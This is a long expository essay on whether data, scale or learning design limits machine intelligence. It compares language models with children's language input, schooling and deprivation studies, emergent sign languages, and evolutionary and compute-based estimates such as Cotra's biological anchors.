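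Prompting the models to reason more carefully made little difference. Li and colleagues tested four models with three instructions, such as to think step by step or to list the necessary conditions first. Only one of the 12 combinations of model and instruction clearly raised S, and only by 0.04. Listing conditions made GPT-5.4 slightly worse because it added requirements that weren't there.

Li and colleagues ran these tests in July 2026, before Astra's release, so we don't know whether Astra makes the same mistakes. A model could plausibly master unfamiliar games and still fail these tests. A wrong assumption in a game soon leads to a move that doesn't work, and the model can then correct itself, but nothing in the car-wash question prompts it to reconsider.

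### Where the gains came from

Between 2024 and 2026, developers trained larger models on different data, used more reinforcement learning and let models reason for longer before answering. The ARC tests provide some evidence about which of these changes mattered. Language models grew enormously from 2019 to 2024 but made little progress on the first ARC test. Scores rose sharply only with OpenAI's reasoning models, o1 and o3. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, even the newest models still did poorly on that test in March 2026 if they couldn't reason before answering.

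This is good evidence that pretraining alone doesn't explain the results, but not that reasoning time explains them instead. Models learned to use that time well through reinforcement learning, which could reinforce only solutions that a pretrained model sometimes found. A large model isn't always essential either. In 2025 a team from Nvidia won a competition on the second version with a score of 24%, using a model of only 4 billion parameters. The team trained it on synthetic puzzles, then trained it further during the test. On a narrow test, suitable data and adaptation can matter more than general knowledge.

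Astra's scores show why one can't simply divide up the credit. ARC Prize tested the same model at six settings for how much it reasons:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Going from no reasoning in the Standard harness to maximum reasoning in the adapter raises the score by 63.4 points. Reasoning accounts for 27.5 of those points (43%) if we increase it first, but only 1.9 (3%) if we change the harness first. The harness accounts for the rest. Neither percentage is more correct, because extra reasoning helps most when the model would otherwise forget what it has worked out.

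The same problem applies to the ingredients of training, but here outsiders can't run the comparison. Each new model may differ from the last in size, data, reinforcement learning and design all at once. To separate their effects, a developer would have to train several large models that differ in only one of these, as researchers have done with small ones. Transformer therefore credits reinforcement learning on the basis of a journalist's judgement rather than a measurement.

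The ARC-AGI-3 paper offers indirect support for the data claim. If reasoning models succeed only where they know the field well and answers can be checked, developers will have to collect knowledge and build checkers for each new field, which is expensive. The paper says human reasoning, by contrast, doesn't depend on knowledge of a field. That seems exaggerated, since doctors reason much better about illness than about contract law. Astra's success a few months later fits the paper's account less well, because nobody had told it the rules of the private games. But the account may still hold for fields where mistakes are harder to detect.

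### Sceptical claims after Astra

It is now hard to maintain that language models can't learn the rules of an unfamiliar world by acting in it, or that they must always need far more trials than people. ARC Prize had expected them to keep needing far more trials. Marcus's complaint that language models lack a world model also no longer holds in general, since Astra tracked objects and predicted the effects of its moves well enough to win.

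Marcus can still draw some support from how it did so. When researchers gave Astra a place to run programs, it wrote tools for each game. For a maze with guards and patrols, it wrote one program to find a route, another to handle combat and a third to predict where the patrols would go. These programs are a form of the symbol manipulation that he thought the field would need. But nobody built the programs' rules into Astra, so a pattern-matching learner can apparently learn to manipulate symbols and use that ability as a tool. Marcus also bet in 2022 that a day's work would turn up many failures of everyday reasoning. He would probably still win that bet on the models that Li and colleagues tested, though a critic now has to choose the questions more carefully.

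These results provide little evidence for or against the scaling hypothesis. Its supporters can cite how quickly models improved, but the models gained new kinds of training and memory as well as size, so their progress doesn't show that size alone would have been enough. The results also don't answer Byrnes's objection about continual learning, since Astra's weights don't change while it plays.

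## Studies of children and schooling

GPT-6 Astra mastered unfamiliar games in fewer moves than people, but, like other leading models, it had presumably learned from more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Children become generally intelligent with far less text. They are the best evidence of how much experience general intelligence needs and how much poor experience can limit it.

### Counting words

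Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, estimated how much language people take in. Children who are spoken to a lot hear up to about a million words a month, or 33,000 a day, while those who are spoken to little hear about 100,000 a month. Reading two or three books a week adds about 10 million words a year.

According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the larger of the Chinese company DeepSeek's two latest models trained on 33 trillion tokens. By a common rule of thumb, a token is about three quarters of an English word, which makes this about 25 trillion words:

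| Person | Words heard or read | The model's words as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Five-year-old who hears little talk | 6 million | about 4 million |
| Five-year-old who hears a lot | 60 million | about 400,000 |
| 20-year-old who hears little and doesn't read | 30 million | about 800,000 |
| 20-year-old who hears and reads a lot | 400 million | about 60,000 |

At a million words a month, a person would need about 2 million years to hear as much as the model read.

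These multiples overstate the difference in sample efficiency, because the model also learns many languages and a great deal of law, medicine and programming that no child knows. But a child can learn something new without that knowledge. Frank points out that even a child who hears very little talk can learn the rules of a new board game at school.

Hearing more speech does seem to matter. *Everyday language input and production in 1,001 children from six continents* (2023) found that children who heard more adult talk made more speech-like sounds, and that their families' social and economic status made no measurable difference. This is only a correlation, and talkative children may also get adults to talk more.

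### What a child sees

Yann LeCun objects that counting words leaves out most of what a child learns from. In recent talks, he has estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and that about 2 million nerve fibres carry signals from the eyes at roughly 1 byte per second each:

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds per hour × 2,000,000 bytes per second ≈ 1.15 × 10^14 bytes

At about 3 bytes per token, 33 trillion tokens come to 1 × 10^14 bytes. By this count, a four-year-old has seen about as much data as one of the largest language models was trained on. In an earlier version of this estimate, LeCun assumed 10 bytes per second for each optic nerve fibre and concluded that the child had seen 50 times as much data as the models of the time were trained on.

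However, the number of bytes doesn't measure how much there is to learn from them. By LeCun's formula, a baby takes in 7.2 billion bytes during an hour of staring at a ceiling, the same as during an hour in a busy kitchen. The sentence "That mushroom is poisonous" is fewer than 30 bytes and could save someone's life. People who are blind from birth receive none of this visual data, yet they become just as intelligent, although they also learn a lot about the physical world through touch and hearing.

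LeCun also says that people upload 16,000 hours of video to YouTube about every half hour. If only the amount of visual data mattered, developers would have had enough long ago. His argument therefore makes a data shortage seem less likely to be the main obstacle, which fits his view that machines need a different design to learn from what they see.

The comparison with the learner driver from Florida also depends on what counts as experience. If she averaged 30 miles per hour, her 50 supervised hours covered 1,500 miles. Transformer reports 200 million miles for Waymo's system, about 130,000 times as many. But a 16-year-old has also been awake for roughly 80,000 hours, during which she has learned to judge distances, predict where people will walk and understand spoken instructions. At the same average speed, Waymo's cars have driven for about 6.7 million hours, only about 80 times as long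 as she has been awake.

Even that comparison isn't quite fair to either side. Most of her childhood taught her little about driving, and the Waymo figure excludes simulated driving. However, the system may have needed far fewer than the 200 million miles it has driven to match a new driver.

### Models trained on children's recordings

Researchers can test what a child's experience teaches by training a network on recordings of it. In 2024, Wai Keen Vong and three colleagues trained a network on 61 hours of video from a camera that one child wore on his head at intervals between the ages of six and 25 months. The network learned to match the pictures with transcripts of what people were saying at the time. When it had to choose which of four pictures went with a word such as "ball", it was right about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

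The recordings covered only about 1% of the child's waking hours, so a general learner can pick up some word meanings from very little experience. But the words the network learned were mostly names for visible objects, and it didn't learn to form sentences. It also received speech as written words, whereas a baby has to find the words in a stream of sound.

*EgoBabyVLM* (2026) describes a much larger collection called BabyView, with 863 hours of video from 31 children. Feng, Tan and Frank (2026), in *Baby Scale*, used transcripts from 20 English-speaking families in a later release. They trained a separate language model on each family's conversations, then trained others on mixtures of families. One test asked which of two sentences was grammatical, and another which of two everyday situations was plausible, so guessing would score 50% on both. These are the results for a version of GPT-2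 with 124 million parameters:

| Training text | Tokens | Grammar | Everyday knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| One family (average of 20) | 142,000 | 55.2% | 50.2% |
| The family with the most speech | 726,000 | 58.1% | 50.1% |
| A mixture of all 20 families | 734,000 | 56.6% | 50.3% |
| Everything from all 20 families | 2.8 million | 67.1% | 50.1% |

More speech improved the models' grammar but didn't measurably improve their knowledge of the world. Mixing families without adding more speech didn't reliably help either. Feng and colleagues suggest that conversations at home may include too little about the wider world, which children might learn about from books and trips. Transcripts also leave out what everyone in the room can see, which people seldom describe. The models also had far less speech to learn from than a three-year-old in a talkative family, since all 20 families' speech together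 amounts to less than three months of talk at Frank's upper rate.

Models trained on similar amounts of speech from different families had scores that differed by several points. The better datasets tended to have more varied grammatical patterns and stronger statistical links between neighbouring words. This suggests that data quality matters even at this scale, but the researchers tested 175 text features using only 25 datasets, so some of the associations may be coincidences. Models also improved faster on most tests when they learned from GPT-4-written dialogues between children and caregivers. These dialogues may have covered more subjects than real family conversations, though GPT-4 had learned about them from an enormous amount of text.

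### The BabyLM Challenge

The BabyLM Challenge is an annual competition, started in 2023, to train the best language model on no more text than a child might take in. In *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) kept the usual limits of 10 million and 100 million words for that year's main categories and added a category for models that learn English, Dutch and Chinese.

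The main grammar test, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, such as "The keys to the cabinet are missing" and "The keys to the cabinet is missing". A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reports that the best entry it reviewed scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. Individual people score close to 90%.

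The models do much worse on the constructions that linguists have long debated. To turn "The boy who is smiling is happy" into a question, an English speaker moves the second "is" and says "Is the boy who is smiling happy?" Moving the first "is" is a statistical shortcut that works for short sentences such as "The boy is happy", but here it produces "Is the boy who smiling is happy?" Models trained on transcripts of family conversations didn't reliably learn the correct rule. In a later study, GPT-2 models trained on up to 50 million words scored barely above chance on questions like this, and more text didn't help.

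The word limits also understate how much text the models process. Until 2025, the competition let developers train a model on the same text any number of times. It now allows ten passes, so a model with 100 million words can still process a billion in total. According to research that Bazin and colleagues cite, children process grammar much as adults do by the age of five, after hearing about 50 million words, or one-twentieth as many.

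In 2026, progress has come partly from better text. On 6 May, the best scores on BLiMP and its Dutch and Chinese equivalents were between 78% and 82%, according to *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026). The model described in *Qwenfant* (Edman and Fraser, 2026) later took first place in the multilingual category, scoring 11 points above the organisers' baseline. Edman and Fraser used an existing language model to condense the English text and translate it into Dutch and Chinese, and they also changed the training. But the existing model had presumably been trained on far more language than a child hears, so the result is better evidence for the value of concise text than for what can be learned from a child's input.

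Some abilities seem to need much more data than grammar does. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some entries came close to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on the grammar benchmark BLiMP, but did worse than Llama and people on a broader set of language tasks. The organisers had also hoped to explain some tasks to the models in a prompt, but models trained on so little text couldn't reliably learn that way. They cite a finding that the internal mechanism needed to learn from a prompt develops only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. Children can learn a board game from an explanation after hearing far fewer words than that.

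### Better data or a better learner

A supporter of the data claim could reply that children get better data. Frank suggests that, besides any structure they are born with, children may benefit from seeing and touching what people talk about and from taking part in conversations that adults adapt to them. Researchers have tried to give models rough equivalents of both advantages, with disappointing results so far.

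Training language models on speech addressed to children did not consistently help. Models trained on 4.3 million words of family conversation scored the same on BLiMP, a grammar test, as models trained on the same amount of Wikipedia, though in another study a child-oriented mixture worked better. Many children also hear little such speech. Bazin and colleagues cite a study of the Tsimane, a forager-farmer people in Bolivia, which found that adults seldom talk directly to young children. Presenting simple sentences before complex ones, as adults partly do with children, hasn't reliably improved models either.

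Adding pictures has not helped much. No entry beat the baselines in the 2024 competition's category for text with images, and the only entry in 2025 also scored below them. In another 2025 category, a larger language model acted as a teacher by responding to the output of the model being trained. The best entry in that category scored 54.4 on the organisers' language tasks, compared with 58.4 for the best entry trained only on text.

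These tests are a poor imitation of childhood. Captioned photographs don't let a learner drop a spoon and see what happens, as a baby can, and a teacher model has no information about what the learner is looking at or wants. The results show that simple versions of seeing and taking part aren't enough for present networks, but not that these experiences are unimportant for children.

Changing the learner has made a clearer difference. GPT-2 scored 75% on BLiMP after training on 100 million words, while a network called ELC-BERT scored 80% after training on only 10 million. ELC-BERT learns by filling in hidden words from the text on both sides rather than by predicting the next word, and each of its layers can draw on all the earlier ones. These differences in design and training task apparently outweighed GPT-2's tenfold advantage in text, although ELC-BERT may have reread its text more often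 and the two datasets were not identical. Charpentier and colleagues also found that the most effective entries in 2025 changed the network or the way it learned.

Children become generally intelligent after hearing fewer than 100 million words, so current models must need trillions because of how they learn, not because intelligence requires it. This counts against the strongest form of the claim that data is the bottleneck, which says that the learner hardly matters. But it doesn't show that a machine must learn as efficiently as a child, since a developer who has trillions of tokens can use them.

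### Luria's interviews

People also give answers that look like failures of reasoning, and schooling seems to affect how often they do. In the early 1930s, the Soviet psychologist A. R. Luria interviewed peasants in Uzbekistan, many of whom had never been to school. He told one that where there is always snow, all bears are white, and that Novaya Zemlya always has snow, then asked what colour the bears are there. The man said he had seen only black bears, and "I do not talk of what I have not seen." In another interview, Luria said that there are no camels in Germany and that the city of B is in Germany, then asked whether B has camels. The peasant said a large city should have camels, but a village would probably have no room for them.

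Alexander used these interviews in his 2022 exchange with Marcus to support his view that logic grows out of pattern matching. He argued that people learn to reason formally only if they grow up in a culture that practises abstract thought.

Alexander also asked a five-year-old Marcus's questions for GPT-3. The child got 73% right, compared with 63% for GPT-3. This is an anecdote about one child, and on a short list a ten-point gap could be just one or two answers. He also quoted an anonymous forum post about prisoners who supposedly couldn't imagine having skipped breakfast. Nobody can check who wrote the post or how they tested anyone, so it isn't evidence.

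Luria's interviews could also mean that schooling taught people the conventions of the test instead of a new ability to reason. The man who wouldn't guess the colour of the bears added that he could believe an old man who had been there and seen a white one. This is a sensible rule about testimony, and applying it takes reasoning. He didn't accept a stranger's premise as fact, whereas pupils get years of practice at accepting such premises, for example when a teacher asks about a man who buys 60 melons.

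Later research supports this interpretation. In 2005, Maria Dias, Antonio Roazzi and Paul Harris reported that adults in Brazil with little or no schooling reasoned more readily from unfamiliar premises when the experimenter said the premises described a distant planet. This made it clear that they should take the premises for granted. Luria himself found that even brief schooling greatly changed people's answers. He thought schooling had changed how they reasoned, but people can learn a convention much faster than a new mental ability.

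The interviews are therefore weaker evidence for Alexander's view than he thought, but they support his more modest point that one can't infer from a strange answer that an ability is missing. When GPT-3 wrote that a lawyer wore a bathing suit to court, it may have lacked common sense, or it may have been continuing the passage as a comic story. Developers now train models to follow instructions, which teaches them what a questioner expects, much as school teaches children.

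### What a year of school adds

People who spend longer at school score higher on intelligence tests, partly because people with high scores tend to stay at school longer. In 2018, Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined 42 datasets, covering more than 600,000 people, from studies that tried to separate the two effects. The studies used three designs:

| Who the researchers compared | Gain per extra year of school |
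|---|---|
| People with the same test score in childhood who then stayed at school for different lengths of time | 1.2 IQ points |
| People who went to school before and after a change in the law, such as a higher leaving age | 2.1 IQ points |
| Children born just before and just after the cut-off date for starting school | 5.2 IQ points |

On this scale the average score is 100, and about two thirds of people score between 85 and 115. The estimate based on birthdays may be the largest because those children took the tests soon after the extra schooling, while many people in the other studies took them decades later. Each design has weaknesses. For example, two children with the same score may differ in ambition, and a government that raises the leaving age may improve its schools at the same time.

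Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found the gains in every broad type of ability they examined, and the gains persisted into old age. But gains can last without being general. School might teach vocabulary, arithmetic and a habit of checking one's work, all of which raise test scores, without making people quicker to learn something unfamiliar.

In 2015, Ritchie and two colleagues studied whether schooling improves general ability or particular skills, using data on about 1,100 Scots who took intelligence tests at 11 and again at about 70. People with more schooling did better at 70 than their scores at 11 would predict. The pattern across the different tests fitted separate gains in particular skills better than an increase in the general ability that all the tests share. This is one observational study, so it doesn't settle the question.

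A large collection of lasting skills counts towards general intelligence if the standard is breadth, but may count for little by Chollet's standard. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob also estimated the effect of the amount of schooling, not its quality.

### Children in institutions

The Bucharest Early Intervention Project provides much stronger evidence that the quality of experience matters. Researchers studied 136 young children in Romanian institutions, where a few carers looked after many children and seldom had time to talk or play with them. They randomly assigned half of the children to foster families that the project had recruited and supported, while the rest received the usual care.

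At four and a half, the children assigned to foster families had an average IQ of 81, compared with 73 for the others. The children were assigned at random, so initial differences between the two groups are unlikely to explain the gap. Children who moved before about age two tended to benefit more. At 18, the foster group was still ahead on average.

A comparison group of children from the same city who had always lived with their own families averaged 109. That difference is harder to interpret because nobody assigned those children to family life at random, and the children in institutions may have had poorer health or nutrition from birth.

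The study shows that very poor early experience can limit a person's general abilities, and that better care partly repairs the harm. But a foster family provides affection, security and play as well as conversation, so we can't treat the eight points as the effect of better information. Because the study compares severe neglect with fairly ordinary care, it also doesn't show that improving an ordinary childhood would have similar effects, and children may need only a reasonable minimum.

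We can't infer anything about machines from the size of these effects, because a network doesn't need affection and has no stress hormones to disturb its training. A developer can also retrain a network from scratch on better data, but a child who missed the right care in the first two years can't repeat them. Bad early training might still harm a network in ways that later training only partly repairs, but testing that requires experiments on networks.

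### Children who surpass their input

Poor input doesn't always limit what a child learns. Jenny Singleton and Elissa Newport studied Simon (a pseudonym), a deaf boy who learned American Sign Language from his deaf parents. His parents had started learning it only in their teens and made many mistakes, and Simon had almost no contact with anyone who signed better. Yet at seven, his grammar was much more consistent than theirs. On most of the forms the researchers tested, he did as well as children whose parents had signed from birth.

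Simon's parents used most of the right forms often enough that he didn't have to invent them. He could work out the pattern and ignore the exceptions, much as a majority vote removes scattered errors. In experiments with invented languages, Newport and Carla Hudson Kam found that children tend to make inconsistent patterns regular, while adults tend to copy the inconsistencies, as a language model does at a temperature of 1.

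Until the late 1970s, most deaf Nicaraguans lived apart from one another and used improvised gestures with their hearing families. New schools in Managua then brought hundreds of deaf children together. The teachers had little success teaching them Spanish and lip-reading, but the children combined their gestures into a shared system. Younger children who joined them later turned it into a full language.

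In 2004, Ann Senghas and two colleagues documented one of these changes by asking people to describe a cartoon in which a cat rolls down a hill. The gestures that hearing Nicaraguans made while speaking Spanish showed the rolling and the descent in a single movement, as did the signing of most of the first group. Signers who joined the community later more often used one sign for rolling and another for going down. Separate signs can be reused, so someone who knows the signs for "roll" and "up" can describe rolling uphill without having seen anyone describe it. This is the systematic recombination that Fodor and Pylyshyn considered essential to thought, and it was rare in the signing that the later signers learned from as children.

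Nicaraguan Sign Language is stronger evidence than Simon's case that learners can create structure mostly missing from their examples. But the language took several groups of children to develop, and deaf children who grow up without other signers develop useful gestures but no full language. Both cases concern language, which human brains may be especially well prepared to learn, so neither shows that children can make up for poor teaching in algebra or medicine.

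The Nicaraguan children's language became richer even though they learned it mainly from one another's signing, which resembles the kind of training that can cause model collapse. One difference is that the children used the language to get things done, which gave them an outside check on it. If a sign confused other children, the signer could see that it had failed and try another.

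## Comparisons with evolution

The Nicaraguan children gave their language more structure than their examples contained, so some of that structure must have come from the children themselves. Some of what children bring to learning comes from evolution, the only process known to have produced general intelligence from scratch. Supporters of current methods argue that if blind trial and error could produce it, deliberate training should do so faster. Critics reply that networks lack what hundreds of millions of years of evolution built into the brain.

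### Turing's child machine

The comparison dates from the beginning of the field. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) considered how to program a machine to pass for a person in a typed conversation. He guessed that the program would need no more than about a billion binary digits of storage. He could write about 1,000 digits a day, and at that rate sixty people would need fifty years to write the program, so he wanted a quicker method.

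Turing's solution was to program something like a child's mind and then educate it. He hoped that a child's brain resembled a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", because a simple mechanism would be easy to program. The first child machine would probably learn poorly, so the experimenter would have to try many. He compared the machine's structure to hereditary material, changes in the structure to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection.

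He expected this process to be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can often think of a fix. But he left open how much to build in at the start. One option was a complete system of logical inference, which is close to what Marcus later recommended.

### Why training could be faster

Turing also noticed a limit on teaching by reward and punishment. If the pupil has no other source of information, the amount of information it receives can't exceed the number of rewards and punishments. A child who had to discover the words of a poem by guessing, and was hit for every wrong guess, would be hit many times before learning it.

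Natural selection has a similar limit. *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn* (Zador, 2019) describes evolution as a kind of reinforcement learning in which the reward is an animal's number of offspring. An animal may make millions of decisions in its life, but this single number doesn't show which of them helped. Assuming 25 years per generation, only about 240,000 generations have passed in the roughly six million years since the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated.

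Pretraining computes a penalty for every token, which comes to 33 trillion for DeepSeek's largest model. Developers average these penalties over large batches, so batches of 30 million tokens would give only about a million updates. But each update moves every parameter in a calculated direction, whereas a mutation is random and usually useless or harmful.

Evolution also didn't select specifically for intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, point out that a better brain can require more energy and delay an animal's maturity, and that learning ability is of little use to an animal that will probably die young. Much of natural selection concerns other things, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites. An AI developer, by contrast, can reward ability directly and arrange training tasks in order of difficulty.

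Genes can't carry learned skills either. A squirrel that has learned its way around a forest can't pass that knowledge on to its young through its genes. People partly overcome this by teaching, which takes years, but a developer can copy everything a network has learned by copying a file.

These advantages help a model learn whatever training rewards more quickly, but that may not be general intelligence. Survival in the real world tests an enormous range of abilities at once, and nobody had to design that test. The next-token penalty is much more precise, but it measures only how well a model predicts text.

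### From chimpanzees to humans

In his 2022 exchange with Marcus, Alexander argued that the roughly five million years between chimpanzees and humans were enough for evolution to enlarge the brain but not to produce a fundamentally new design. The human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's. If most of the difference in intelligence came from this enlargement, a neural network might also gain new abilities just by getting larger.

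Zador doubts that scaling up present methods will be enough, but he agrees with much of the biology. The neocortex, the part of the brain most involved in human reasoning, already had its basic organisation about 100 million years ago. He knows of no evidence that the human brain uses any fundamental principle that a mouse's does not. He concludes that reaching mouse-level intelligence may be the hard part, and human intelligence may then be a small step away. Alexander's argument therefore supports the scaling hypothesis only if present networks already have something as good as the design that apes and mice share.

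Five million years may also have been enough for an important change in the brain's design. The human and chimpanzee genomes differ in about 35 million single letters, or roughly 9 megabytes at 2 bits per letter. Most of these differences probably have no effect. But even 1% of them would come to about 90 kilobytes, and a programmer can describe the design of a transformer in less than that. The genetic difference is therefore large enough to include such a change, though this doesn't show that one happened.

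Brain size alone can't explain human intelligence. An elephant's brain is about three times as heavy as a human's, though most of its neurons are in the cerebellum, which mainly helps control movement.

Part of the gap may also come from what humans learn from one another. An adult human has a language and skills that earlier generations took thousands of years to develop, while a chimpanzee learns much less from others. A modest change in the brain that made language possible could therefore have had a huge effect by giving every child much better material to learn from. If so, the step from apes to humans supports the data claim at least as well as it supports the scaling hypothesis.

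### What a newborn inherits

Zador's main argument is that animals don't have time to learn most of what they do. A colt can walk within hours, and a spider can hunt as soon as it hatches. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different lengths and shapes, and a mouse raised by foster parents of another species still digs like its biological parents. Human babies have inborn preferences too. According to Transformer, babies minutes old would rather look at blobs arranged like a smiling face than at other patterns.

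Natural selection favours abilities that are present at birth. Suppose two species end up equally capable, but one performs at 98% of its adult level from birth while the other starts at 50% and needs a month to catch up. The first will outcompete the second, because more of its young survive and it can reproduce sooner. Learning is worth the delay when it leads to better performance in the end, especially if the environment changes quickly. A fruit-eating animal may inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it must learn where the local groves are.

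Inherited structure and learning often work together. Rats have brain cells that each become active in a particular place, and together these cells form a map of the rat's surroundings. Young rats form these maps the first time they explore outside the nest, so the ability to make maps is inborn, but the rat still has to learn each map. A child who learns a word from a few examples may similarly be filling in a structure present from birth, whereas a language model starts with random weights.

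The genome sets a limit on how detailed this inheritance can be. The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs, each of which is one of four possibilities and so carries at most 2 bits:

3.1 billion × 2 bits = 6.2 billion bits ≈ 775 megabytes

Zador compares the genome with a list of all the connections in the brain. He assumes 100 billion neurons with at least 1,000 connections each. It takes about 37 bits to pick out one neuron from 100 billion, so the list would need

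10^14 connections × 37 bits ≈ 3.7 × 10^15 bits ≈ 460 terabytes

This is about 600,000 times the capacity of the genome, which also has to specify the rest of the body. Chris Rands and three colleagues estimated in 2014 that natural selection preserves only about 8% of the human genome, which would leave roughly 60 megabytes of useful information.

The genome of a very simple animal could list every connection between its neurons. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so a table of which neurons connect to which needs only about 91,000 bits, while the worm's genome holds about 200 million. In a larger brain, the genome has to encode rules instead. The rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours" is enough to wire a grid of any size. Other rules can use molecules on the cell surface as markers, so that cells with one kind of marker connect to cells with another. The genome can also specify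 a small circuit that the brain repeats many times, and how experience should strengthen or weaken connections.

Such rules can greatly reduce the data a learner needs, even if they are short. The rule that makes a network convolutional, for example, fits in a few lines of code. So the small size of the genome rules out detailed inborn knowledge of most subjects, but not a powerful inductive bias.

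In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever discussed how much of human learning ability depends on this inheritance. He said present models generalise far worse than people. One explanation is that evolution gave people useful priors, meaning assumptions a learner starts with before seeing any data. He found this convincing for vision, hearing and movement, which mattered to our ancestors for hundreds of millions of years. But people also learn mathematics and programming well, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared us for them specifically. He took this as a sign that people may have a better way of learning.

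Evolution would still have had to produce that better way of learning, but it could fit in the genome much more easily than knowledge of any subject. New skills may also reuse older abilities. Reading is too recent for the brain to have evolved circuits for it, yet most readers use much the same brain area to read, perhaps because that area was already good at recognising shapes. Programming might likewise draw on older abilities for language and planning.

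### Compressing a network's first wiring

In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) tested whether a small set of rules can give a network useful abilities before it has learned anything. They used a small network as the genome and a larger one as the brain. Each neuron in the large network has a binary label. The small network receives the labels of two neurons and calculates the strength of the connection between them. It has too few parameters to memorise every connection, so it has to find general rules.

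The researchers trained the large network on a task for a short time, then trained the small network to reproduce the resulting connections as well as it could. They used its imperfect copy as the large network's new starting point and repeated the process many times. These were the results for recognising handwritten digits and for sorting photographs into ten categories, where guessing would score 10% on either task:

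| Task | Compression | Correct before any training | Correct after full training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | about 98% |
| Photographs | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

So a network can start with most of its final ability even if its "genome" is hundreds of times smaller than its wiring. However, the photograph network didn't learn any faster. It followed the same learning curve as a network with random weights, but started further along it. If human babies learn efficiently because of their genes, they must have inherited more than this kind of head start.

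Compression sometimes helped with a new task. The researchers used rules learned from photographs to set the first layer of a network learning to read house numbers. This network reached 50% accuracy after 3.2 passes through the data, while a network with an exact copy of the trained first layer needed 4.8. The first layers of such networks usually detect simple features such as edges, and the compression may have kept these while discarding details that mattered only for the original photographs. But rules learned from handwritten digits slightly slowed learning to recognise clothes.

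The experiment shows that compact rules can store abilities, but not how evolution finds those rules. Shuvaev and colleagues used gradient descent for both networks and copied learned connections back into the "genome", which animals can't do. The brain would also need far greater compression than any network in the experiment.

### Counting the computation

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, used biology to estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI system, one that would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. As the research organisation Epoch AI explains, her framework treats computation as a key bottleneck to progress, so it starts from a different premise than the claim that training data is the bottleneck.

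One of her estimates was based on a human lifetime. She assumed that the brain does the equivalent of about 10^15 arithmetic operations per second. Over a billion seconds, or about 32 years, this comes to

10^15 × 10^9 = 10^24 operations

A textbook by CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety, explains that a machine might need more because the things people build are generally less efficient than their counterparts in nature. Cotra's median estimate from this approach was about 10^28 operations, and she gave the approach only 5% of the weight in her forecast.

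Another estimate covered all the computation in animals' nervous systems since the first neurons evolved. She put this at about 10^25 operations per second, on average, for 10^16 seconds:

10^25 × 10^16 = 10^41 operations

Both can be compared with a training run of 5 × 10^26 operations, the figure that Mohri and colleagues give for the largest pretraining runs:

| | Operations | Compared with the training run |
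|---|---|---|
| One human lifetime to age 32 | 10^24 | 500 times smaller |
| Cotra's median for a machine, based on a lifetime | 10^28 | 20 times larger |
| All of evolution | 10^41 | 200 trillion times larger |

The figure for the training run is an outside estimate, since companies seldom publish theirs, but it is much more certain than the other figures. Nobody knows how many operations per second a computer would need to match the brain. Joseph Carlsmith, whose report Cotra relied on, considered anything from 10^13 to 10^17 plausible. On that range, the training run used as much computation as a brain does in five to 50,000 lifetimes.

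The estimate for evolution is far less certain. Shulman and Bostrom made a similar calculation, in which most of the neurons belong to insects. They concluded that replaying a billion years of evolution in one year would take between 10^31 and 10^44 operations per second, depending mainly on how much detail a simulated neuron needs. Their stated assumptions put the lower end nearer 10^34. They add that an engineer could avoid much of evolution's waste, but can't say whether this would reduce the total by five, ten or 25 orders of magnitude. If Cotra's 10^41 were reduced by five orders, the computation would still be two billion times larger than the training run, but a reduction of 15 orders would make it smaller than the training run.

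*Bio Anchors* reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a critic of Cotra's method, thinks the computation needed for training should lie somewhere between that of a childhood and that of the whole of evolution. This is reasonable, but the range spans about 17 orders of magnitude, so it hardly narrows the forecast. The lifetime estimate is more informative. If it is even roughly right, developers already use more computation than a person's brain does in 32 years, so a shortage of computation can't be the only reason that models need so much more text than children. Other possible explanations are the brain's inherited structure, the way it learns and the kind of experience it gets.

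### Selection by survival of the observers

Shulman and Bostrom point out a flaw in arguments from evolution, which usually assume that, since intelligence evolved on Earth, producing it wasn't extraordinarily difficult. Whether intelligence evolves on most planets with life or on only one in 10^1000, everyone who wonders about the question lives on a planet where it did evolve. Our existence is therefore what we should expect on either theory, and by this reasoning we can't use it to determine which is true.

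Philosophers disagree about this conclusion. Suppose a million planets have life. One theory predicts that intelligent life evolves on all of them, another predicts that it evolves on only one, and the two theories seem equally likely at first. Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were randomly selected from all the observers who actually exist. Under either theory, every observer finds that intelligence evolved on their planet, so the two theories remain equally likely.

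The self-indication assumption adds that people should treat their own existence as evidence for theories with more observers. The first theory has a million times as many civilisations, so it becomes a million times as likely. Critics object that this draws a very strong conclusion about the universe from almost no evidence. Under the same rule, a person would become certain that there are infinitely many observers like them, provided they initially gave this any chance.

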